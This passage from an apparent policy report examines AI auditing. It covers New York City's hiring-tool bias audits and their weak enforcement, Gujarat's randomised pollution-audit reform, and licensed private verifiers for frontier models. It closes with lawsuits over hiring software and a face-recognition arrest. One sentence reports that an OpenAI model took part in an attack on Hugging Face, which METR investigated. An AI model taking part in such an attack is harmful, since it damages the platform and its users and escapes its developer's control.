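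At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386, or 2.3%, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit in the city's format can contain 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 40% of such audits would have at least one. Some low ratios would result from chance in small groups, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

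Many of the audits were poor evidence of whether the tools were biased. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores couldn't show how the tool treats people. The impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one, so it should never exceed 1.0, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above that. In most of these cases, the auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

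JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audit results for HireVue tools that seemed to come from the same analyses. The law allows employers to share an audit if they contribute data, and sharing keeps the price down. But someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from shared results how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants, particularly if the companies use different cut-off scores.

The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that some applicants' race or sex was unknown. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city bars auditors from guessing the missing details, which avoids the inaccuracy that the ICO criticised in British hiring tools but leaves gaps in the results.

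Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and another u applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + u) and (s + u) / (a + u)

when all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the most selected group, so that the reported ratio is 0.8. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.4. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.4.

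Under this assumption, 70% of the true ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing data. When they assumed that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range with little extra work by reporting the selection rate among applicants whose group is unknown, which the law does not require.

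Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, including tools that lacked demographic data on most applicants. The researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

### What auditors say about unpublished results

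Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed from employers and developers. They also worried that the loose rules would let a client choose favourable data and still comply. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules do not specify what access the auditor should have, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

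Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. If this is common, the published audits make hiring tools look less biased than they are. Wright and colleagues found one possible example, an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

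The interviewees gave only their impression of the market, and people who sell audits benefit if the public thinks most tools are biased. But employers do have a reason to hide a bad result, because publishing it gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than a city fine.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His office reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to the vendor guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (RiskTemplate, 2026). Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the reviewers faced some of the same uncertainty about which employers the law covers. One company could account for several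 instances.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints. His announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Applicants most need a regulator's help in these cases.

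The city's 311 telephone line is one of the main ways to complain, and it mishandled 75% of test calls about hiring tools, according to the commercial guide Employsome. The department also asks for information that applicants rarely have: the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An employer that never mentions its software is therefore unlikely to face a complaint. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints.

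The department could have found some violations without a complaint. An employer that posts an audit has usually conceded that the law applies, so an inspector can check whether the audit is out of date or incomplete. For example, the law requires the employer to state when it began using the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits. But if inspectors concentrated on published audits, they would mainly punish employers that had tried to comply. Employers that published nothing would be safer, so such enforcement could reduce the number of audits.

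The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is among the firms that perform the most audits under the law.

### Enforcement since the review

The department has since gained a more aggressive leader, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner around January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the AI strategy Levine set out in autumn 2026 emphasises enforcing existing laws.

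These are signs of greater capacity and intent to enforce Local Law 144, but it is unclear whether the department has yet fined anyone under it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. Lawyers and vendors have been warning employers about tougher enforcement since the Comptroller's review, but both sell help with compliance, so their warnings are weak evidence that enforcement has become tougher.

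The department's powers may also be greater than researchers first thought. Wright and colleagues wrote that the department relies on complaints and cannot investigate proactively. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, although its account mainly concerns consumer protection law. If that power extends to hiring tools, the department could demand records showing how much weight an employer gives to a score, which would settle many of the cases the students could not resolve.

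### The fine and the price of an audit

Whether the fine deters anyone depends partly on the price of an audit. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues report a price, so the table below uses an invented figure of $20,000.

| Days of use the city penalises | Maximum fine | Chance of being fined at which a $20,000 audit pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | None, even if a fine is certain |
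| 30 | $44,000 | 45% |
| 365 | $546,500 | 3.7% |

These fines are calculated for one unaudited tool and exclude penalties for missing notices. Actual fines could be lower, because a 2022 draft penalty schedule set the fine for a first violation at $375 and appeared to reserve the higher amounts for employers already found to have broken the same rule. They could also be higher, because it is unclear from the law whether an employer with several tools or job postings commits several violations a day.

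Poor detection weakens the law's deterrent effect, even though the maximum fine for a full year looks large enough. If the city catches one violation in 17 among the companies it reviews, and reviews one covered employer in ten (another invented figure), a violator has about a 0.6% chance of being caught. The expected fine is then at most about $3,200 a year, so an employer would save money by ignoring the law.

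If 20 customers of one developer share a $20,000 audit, each pays $1,000, which is less than the expected fine. The required arithmetic is also simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their audit firm built to do this in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Collecting reliable data on applicants probably takes more work than calculating the ratios.

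For an employer with a bad result, the larger cost may be a lawsuit prompted by publishing it. A tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case about software that rejected older applicants. If publishing a low ratio raised the chance of a similar settlement by just two percentage points, the expected cost of complying would rise by $7,300. Employers would therefore publish a shared audit only if their own results were good. To change that, larger fines would have to outweigh the legal risk as well as the auditor's bill.

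### A bad design, a weak enforcer or the wrong target

The Comptroller's findings support the view that the law mainly needs a better enforcer. His staff found many more possible violations than the department did, though both applied the same law. If the department had found as many, more employers might have feared a fine.

But enforcement can't make employers do more than the law requires. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women could publish it, give proper notice and keep rejecting them at the same rate. The law relies on applicants to avoid such employers, or on somebody else to sue. Applicants can't do much with the information, because they rarely find the audits and often need the job. They also have nothing to compare the result with, since no employer has to publish the same ratio for its human recruiters.

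The law's definition of a covered tool is another weakness. An employer can avoid the law by saying that its recruiters give the score less weight than an interview. This gives employers some reason to rely less on software, which may be useful, but it leaves applicants unprotected if recruiters follow the score in practice. The earlier police evidence suggests that people sometimes treat a computer's result less cautiously than official procedure requires.

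Critics argue that the audit duty should fall on developers rather than employers, because developers have the data and can change the model. Auditors hired by an employer may have no access to the system. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, so putting the duty on developers would probably require a state or national law.

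Auditing only the developer would not be enough either, because a tool can be fair on average but biased at a particular company. A better rule would probably require the developer to test each product centrally and each employer to check its own results, at least when the employer has enough applicants for meaningful statistics.

Of these explanations, the law's design seems to matter most for applicants. Stronger enforcement would produce more audits, and a duty on developers might produce better ones, but neither would require anyone to correct a biased tool.

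### Proposed changes

Several of the changes that Gerchick and colleagues recommend would be cheap. Employers would send their audits to the city in a standard format, and the city would keep them on one public website. Old audits would stay available instead of disappearing when an employer posts a new one. Employers would also have to register an audit before using a tool, which would give inspectors a list to check against.

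The researchers also want auditors to cover more groups, have greater access to the systems, and test for bias at the cut-off scores employers use. These changes would make audits more expensive. Auditing for disability bias would be especially difficult, because applicants may not want to tell an employer that they have a disability.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns an applicant's data into a simplified score or ranking, no matter how much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove the easiest exemption. It would also require some employers to audit tools that barely affect their decisions, but what a tool produces is much easier to check than how a recruiter used it.

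They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, while accepting that any figure would be arbitrary. A threshold of 0.8 would flag some fair tools. Suppose a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and the audit compares a group of 20 with a much larger group. The smaller group's ratio would fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time by chance. Also requiring the difference to be statistically significant, as the pymetrics researchers did, would prevent most of these false alarms but would miss some real bias against small groups.

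A minimum would also give employers more reason to hide bad results. Legislators could offset this by barring plaintiffs from using a published audit in court if the employer corrected the problem promptly. More employers would then publish their audits, but applicants already harmed by the tool would lose useful evidence.

New York City's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, has called for rules on AI generally, not just in hiring. The Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents Local Law 144 as an example of a city acting because national legislation is missing. Its recommendations draw on principles of good governance and advice from industry leaders.

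### Whether the law changed tools or hiring

No study has shown that the law reduced discrimination or led a developer to correct a tool. The law has led to some assurance work, and Gerchick and colleagues found reports by 11 audit firms. Not all of the spending on this work is beyond what companies would have spent without the law. Pymetrics, for instance, had paid outside researchers to examine its models before the city began enforcement.

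One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using covered tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The law clearly changed that company's hiring but did not necessarily make it fairer, since recruiters' own biases may have replaced any bias in the software. Wright and colleagues think the law may do the most good by making employers discuss whether they need such tools at all, though they have little evidence of how often this happens.

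Comparing audits over time has revealed little about the law's effect. Some of the 2024 reports appear to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports, and most don't identify the version of the tool. If an impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the developer may have improved the software, different people may have applied, or the auditor may have chosen different data. The pymetrics study can't show an effect either, because its records end in December 2022, six months before enforcement began.

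A developer's records could provide a much better test. Researchers could compare selection rates for similar jobs inside and outside the city, before and after July 2023. If the gap between groups narrowed only in New York, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to follow applicants who were screened by people after an employer stopped using the developer's software. Otherwise, the data would omit any bias in those decisions, and the law could appear to have reduced it.

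The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and published report on how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. The report's usefulness will depend on whether the researchers can obtain employers' and developers' records and whether they include applicants who were not hired.

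## What other industries show about who chooses and pays the auditor

Under New York City's law, employers or the developers of their hiring tools choose and pay the bias auditor. Auditors in other industries mostly work under the same arrangement, and researchers have measured how it affects what auditors report. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India.

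### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to control pollution. Factories with a high potential to pollute must hire an outside auditor every year to measure their wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor visits three times and sends a report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator.

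The system had several safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

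Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose 233 for the reform and left 240 under the old system. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
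3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched these "back-checks" received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system. The table combines several of their estimates, so its percentages are approximate.

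| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

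Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories in the reform. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the incentive helped. The larger fee probably would not have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would have spent 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. Without back-checks, the auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

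### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. Part of the overall difference came from a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

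The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions. Factories responded to honest audits where they had a serious penalty to fear, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

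Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution, and they include the cost of new pollution-control equipment but not the cost of running it. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

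About 70% of factories in the reform group submitted audits each year, roughly the same share as under the old system. A similar reform in New York would probably make the published audits more honest, but it would not affect employers that publish nothing.

### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment could work for bias audits in hiring. New York could charge a fee to each employer that uses a covered tool, then use the fees to pay auditors it assigns at random from an approved list. If an audit cost $20,000, the invented figure used earlier, and the city repeated one in five audits, the fee would have to be about $24,000 plus administrative costs.

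Back-checks require something that a second person can measure. In one respect, they suit bias audits better than pollution tests, because waste water changes from day to day, while the same applicant records should always give the same impact ratio. But repeating the calculation would not show whether the client had chosen favourable data, which was the problem that worried New York's auditors. The back-checkers in Gujarat took their own samples of waste water. Back-checkers in hiring would similarly need to draw a fresh sample from the employer's or developer's full records, and the law would have to give them access.

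The back-checker also needs to test the same version of the tool as the auditor. The developer may update its software between the two tests, so it would have to keep a copy of that version. Surprise matters too, because a developer could tune its product to test cases it had already seen, much as factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day.

Diagnostic software is harder to check in this way because experts may disagree about the right answer, as Epic and the University of Michigan did about what counts as sepsis. A regulator that paid auditors for accuracy would first have to decide which definition to use, as Gujarat specifies which pollutants to measure.

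Some audits don't produce a measurement that a second auditor can repeat. If an auditor judges whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate, a second auditor might honestly disagree, and paying the two to agree could encourage both to give the conventional answer. A better check might be to give auditors a system with a hidden fault and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention theoretical work by Rahman on a similar idea, in which an employer secretly changes something that an inspector is supposed to notice. A regulator could, for example, alter a copy of a résumé-screening tool so that it marks down graduates of women's colleges. This method needs the developer's help, and it tests auditors only on faults that somebody has thought of.

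Random assignment also has a drawback when a system takes months to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, as for a financial auditor who has to learn a client's books. A nonrenewable three-year term would keep some of that knowledge without giving the auditor a reason to please the client in order to be rehired.

But the most important difference is what happens after an honest report. Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. New York's law has no equivalent, so making audits there more honest might reveal more bias without reducing it.

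### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the bond's rating, but investors are the ones who rely on it. The 2008 financial crisis drew attention to this conflict of interest, and Duflo and colleagues describe two studies that tried to measure its effects.

Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one rating agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that issued them, which was more business-oriented. The gap between the teams' judgments also predicted which ratings the agency would later downgrade.

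Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result. But the result suggests that a fixed fee is not enough to make an auditor independent, because an agency that receives the same amount for any rating can still lose the client's next contract by giving a bad one.

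Later reforms left the basic arrangement in place. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to go further and make companies change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment in advance. Federal laws also restricted the other services that rating agencies and financial auditors could sell to companies they assess. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

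### When governments do the audits themselves

A government can avoid client-paid auditors by having its own staff do the audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, almost all in the United States. The regimes cover aircraft, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors.

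The paper divides an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only assesses the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies did more of the work when failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify or the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with few companies.

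Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine company procedures and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. A public body might appoint these auditors from a pool. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public testing with a mix of taxes and industry fees, and they estimate very roughly that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff.

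The study describes what governments do but does not measure which regimes prevent more harm. Governments may inspect aircraft themselves because that works better, or because they took on the job long ago and kept it.

By the same reasoning, police face recognition suits public testing because there are few products. Hiring tools are harder because thousands of employers use them. A public body could hardly examine every installation, but it could test the most widely used products and repeat a sample of private audits. Public bodies also have conflicts of interest, as the Home Office showed when it delayed publishing its face search results.

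### Licensed private verifiers

Most current American proposals would put government-licensed private bodies in charge of the audits. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed one version in *Regulatory Markets*. In their scheme, governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators.

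Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a voluntary version. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, developers that choose certification by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes similar legislation, calls these bodies independent verification organisations.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. In the table, "switch" means the developer can hire another approved body next time.

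| Scheme | Status | Who chooses and pays | Who can drop the verifier | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Academic proposal | Developer | Government can revoke the licence; developer can switch | Meets a legal duty |
| Ball | Policy proposal | Developer, if it opts in | Developer can switch or opt out | Protection from some lawsuits |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Developer, if it wants an audit | State can end its approval; developer can switch or stop | An audit that courts can take into account |
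| Connecticut pilot | Law, starts July 2027 | Developer, if it wants verification | Developer can switch or stop | Evidence for use in some private lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 | The largest developers, which must hire one | Developer can switch | Meets a legal duty |

#### California

A weaker version of SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers describes the bill as having failed. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the state's attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

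Legislators removed that presumption. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed further amendments in August that dropped a planned state safety commission and state-written standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to approve verifiers and doesn't require any developer or deployer to hire one. If a company is sued, an audit that meets the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

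The law allows a verifier to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the results. This prevents the most direct form of pressure, but a developer can still hire a more lenient verifier the following year. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random prevented companies from doing this.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with the client during an audit, and people can report misconduct to the state. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from working for the client for 12 months before and after the audit, but legislators dropped those bans.

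Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while BSA still opposed them because national and international standards were unfinished. OpenAI may really want outside checks, but SB 813 also places little burden on developers, since they can decline the audit.

#### Connecticut

Connecticut's consumer protection department can approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot that starts on 1 July 2027. These organisations will assess whether AI models follow best practices for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* (2026) explains that a company can use the verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and cannot use it against the state's attorney general or another state agency.

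This limit makes the pilot more relevant to diagnosis than to hiring. A patient harmed by a missed tumour could sue for personal injury, and the software's developer could present its verification in defence. A rejected job applicant would normally sue for discrimination, so a developer of hiring tools has less to gain from taking part. Connecticut's separate rules on AI in employment do not require a bias audit.

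#### The federal bill and other states

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers of advanced models hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, supported an earlier draft of the bill by comparing verification to an "independent crash test". The comparison is generous if the verifier mainly examines a company's risk management, because a judgment that a company manages risk well is much harder for others to repeat than a crash test.

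The United States still had no federal audit requirement in late October 2026, when Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reviewed the state laws. Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits for developers of the most advanced models. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study a licensing system, and the study could lead to a bill in 2027.

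### What audits of the largest developers involve

These mandatory schemes and the detailed plan by Brundage and colleagues are aimed at developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The plan's levels of assurance do not apply to suppliers of hiring or hospital tools.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all developers of frontier models |
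| 2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Pilot projects, because it is not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Pilot projects, because it is not yet feasible |

Stating how much an auditor took on trust would also be useful for smaller products. A bias audit based on data the employer selected offers weaker assurance than one based on the developer's full records, even if both report a ratio of 0.9. New York requires the audit summary to include the source of the data, but many applicants would not know how to interpret it.

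Brundage and colleagues also propose several protections against conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, contracts would follow standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. California's legislators dropped a version of the waiting period. The plan calls for a non-profit body with power to discipline auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of public companies.

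An investigation in 2026 gives some idea of the cost. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model took part. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. That figure excludes METR's staff costs and is about 20 times the invented price used earlier for a bias audit, although an incident investigation may well need more computing than a routine audit.

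The free access made METR's work possible, but it also made METR dependent on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, which could refuse such help next time. A public fund could pay for the access instead. The money would still go to OpenAI, but OpenAI would no longer decide whether the investigator could afford the work. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack, so a shared fault could have affected its investigation.

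### Whether licensing and competition keep verifiers honest

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman defend private verification. Freedman runs Fathom, so neither is a neutral judge of the idea. They argue that several verifiers would compete for licences by showing that their methods are independent and good enough. The verifiers would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke a licence if a verifier misled it, lost its independence or used outdated methods.

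Competition for a licence could improve quality, because the government chooses who gets one. But once verifiers have licences, they compete for customers, and a developer may prefer one that is quick, cheap and lenient. Gujarat already had certified auditors, a threat of decertification and plenty of competition, with 42 firms working on the factories in the study in the first year of the experiment. Under the old system, competition still drove the average price below the cost of an honest audit.

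Revocation deters a lenient verifier only if the government is likely to find out. Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients, and one of them will leave if it gets an honest bad report. Honesty then costs the verifier 1/n of its business. A false report risks all of its business, with probability p that the government discovers it and revokes the licence. Honesty pays if

p > 1/n

A verifier with 50 clients will be honest if a false report carries a more than 2% chance of losing its licence. With three clients, the chance has to be above 33%. Licensing should therefore work better for bias audits, where one firm can serve many employers, than for audits of the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. The calculation assumes that one honest report does not scare away other clients. If it does, the government has to catch false reports more often.

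Hadfield and Freedman give grounds for revoking a verifier's licence, but no way to discover that a verifier has been lenient. SB 813 requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding, but it does not require anyone to repeat their tests. AB 1405 lets the public report misconduct, but outsiders will rarely know what an auditor found or left out. New York's experience shows how little a regulator may learn from complaints. If California repeated even a small random sample of audits, it would have much better evidence for deciding which verifiers to remove.

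Revoking a licence may also be difficult when there are few verifiers. If Connecticut approves five and then removes one, it loses a fifth of them. Under a compulsory scheme like the FRONTIER Act, losing a verifier might prevent developers from getting their audits on time, so officials would have a reason to overlook poor work. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, would be easier to use.

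Defenders can also argue that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. That collapse presumably frightened other auditors, but the risk of it had not stopped Andersen from approving the accounts. Duflo and colleagues did find some evidence that auditors in Gujarat who were known for accuracy could charge more, so some customers evidently valued honest work.

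Courts and insurers might also value a careful audit. If a verifier's approval counts only as evidence, as in California, a victim's lawyer can attack a careless audit, which gives the developer a reason to buy a good one. An Ohio bill would instead have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care. Developers would then have more reason to seek verification but less reason to care about its quality, because the victim would have to overcome that presumption. AI Frontiers prefers mandatory insurance because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk.

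Under Gujarat's reform, private firms still audited the factories, but the factories could no longer hire or drop them, and someone else regularly repeated their measurements. None of the American schemes in the table clearly includes either change. Random back-checks of auditors' measurements would probably be easier to add, since developers could still choose a verifier with the right expertise.

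## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

A firm that expects to pay for the harm its AI causes has an incentive to test the system first. The strength of that incentive depends on how often the people harmed sue, how often they win and how much they recover. Cases over hiring, policing and medical care give some idea of all three, although the best-known ones have so far produced little money.

### Mobley v. Workday

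Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the recruitment software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was turned down every time. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours, and the plaintiffs question whether anyone had read the applications.

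Applicants who allege discrimination normally sue the employer, and HR Brew quotes a commentator who considers the case against Workday unusual because it targets the vendor. The court first had to decide whether federal discrimination law applied to Workday. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted that it could be an employer's "agent", since its customers had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says she ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes. Otherwise, an employer could blame the software, and the vendor could respond that it had not hired anyone.

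The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. That left a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group.

In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She reasoned that the central question, whether the system disadvantages older people, has the same answer for all of them, however much weight each employer gives the system's scores. At that stage she applied a standard close to plausibility and did not decide whether the allegation was true, leaving the evidence for later. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

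The rulings in 2026 mostly favored the plaintiffs. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. She dismissed some California claims but let the plaintiffs rewrite them, and Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the new versions survived because Workday is headquartered in the state.

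In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters at hundreds of employers made the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

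So far the court has neither awarded money nor ordered Workday to change its tools. The March hearing will largely determine how much Workday could lose. Suppose, for illustration, that each age claim is worth $10,000. Hardly anyone would pay lawyers and statisticians to pursue one claim alone, but 15,000 claims together would be worth $150 million.

The case may have influenced Workday's spending on assurance. Fortune (2025) reports that the company announced two third-party accreditations for responsible AI in June 2025, the month after Lin's order. But accreditations take time to arrange, and Workday may have sought them for other reasons, such as winning customers.

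### The Detroit arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

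Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 plus legal fees. It also agreed that its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department also had to review cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

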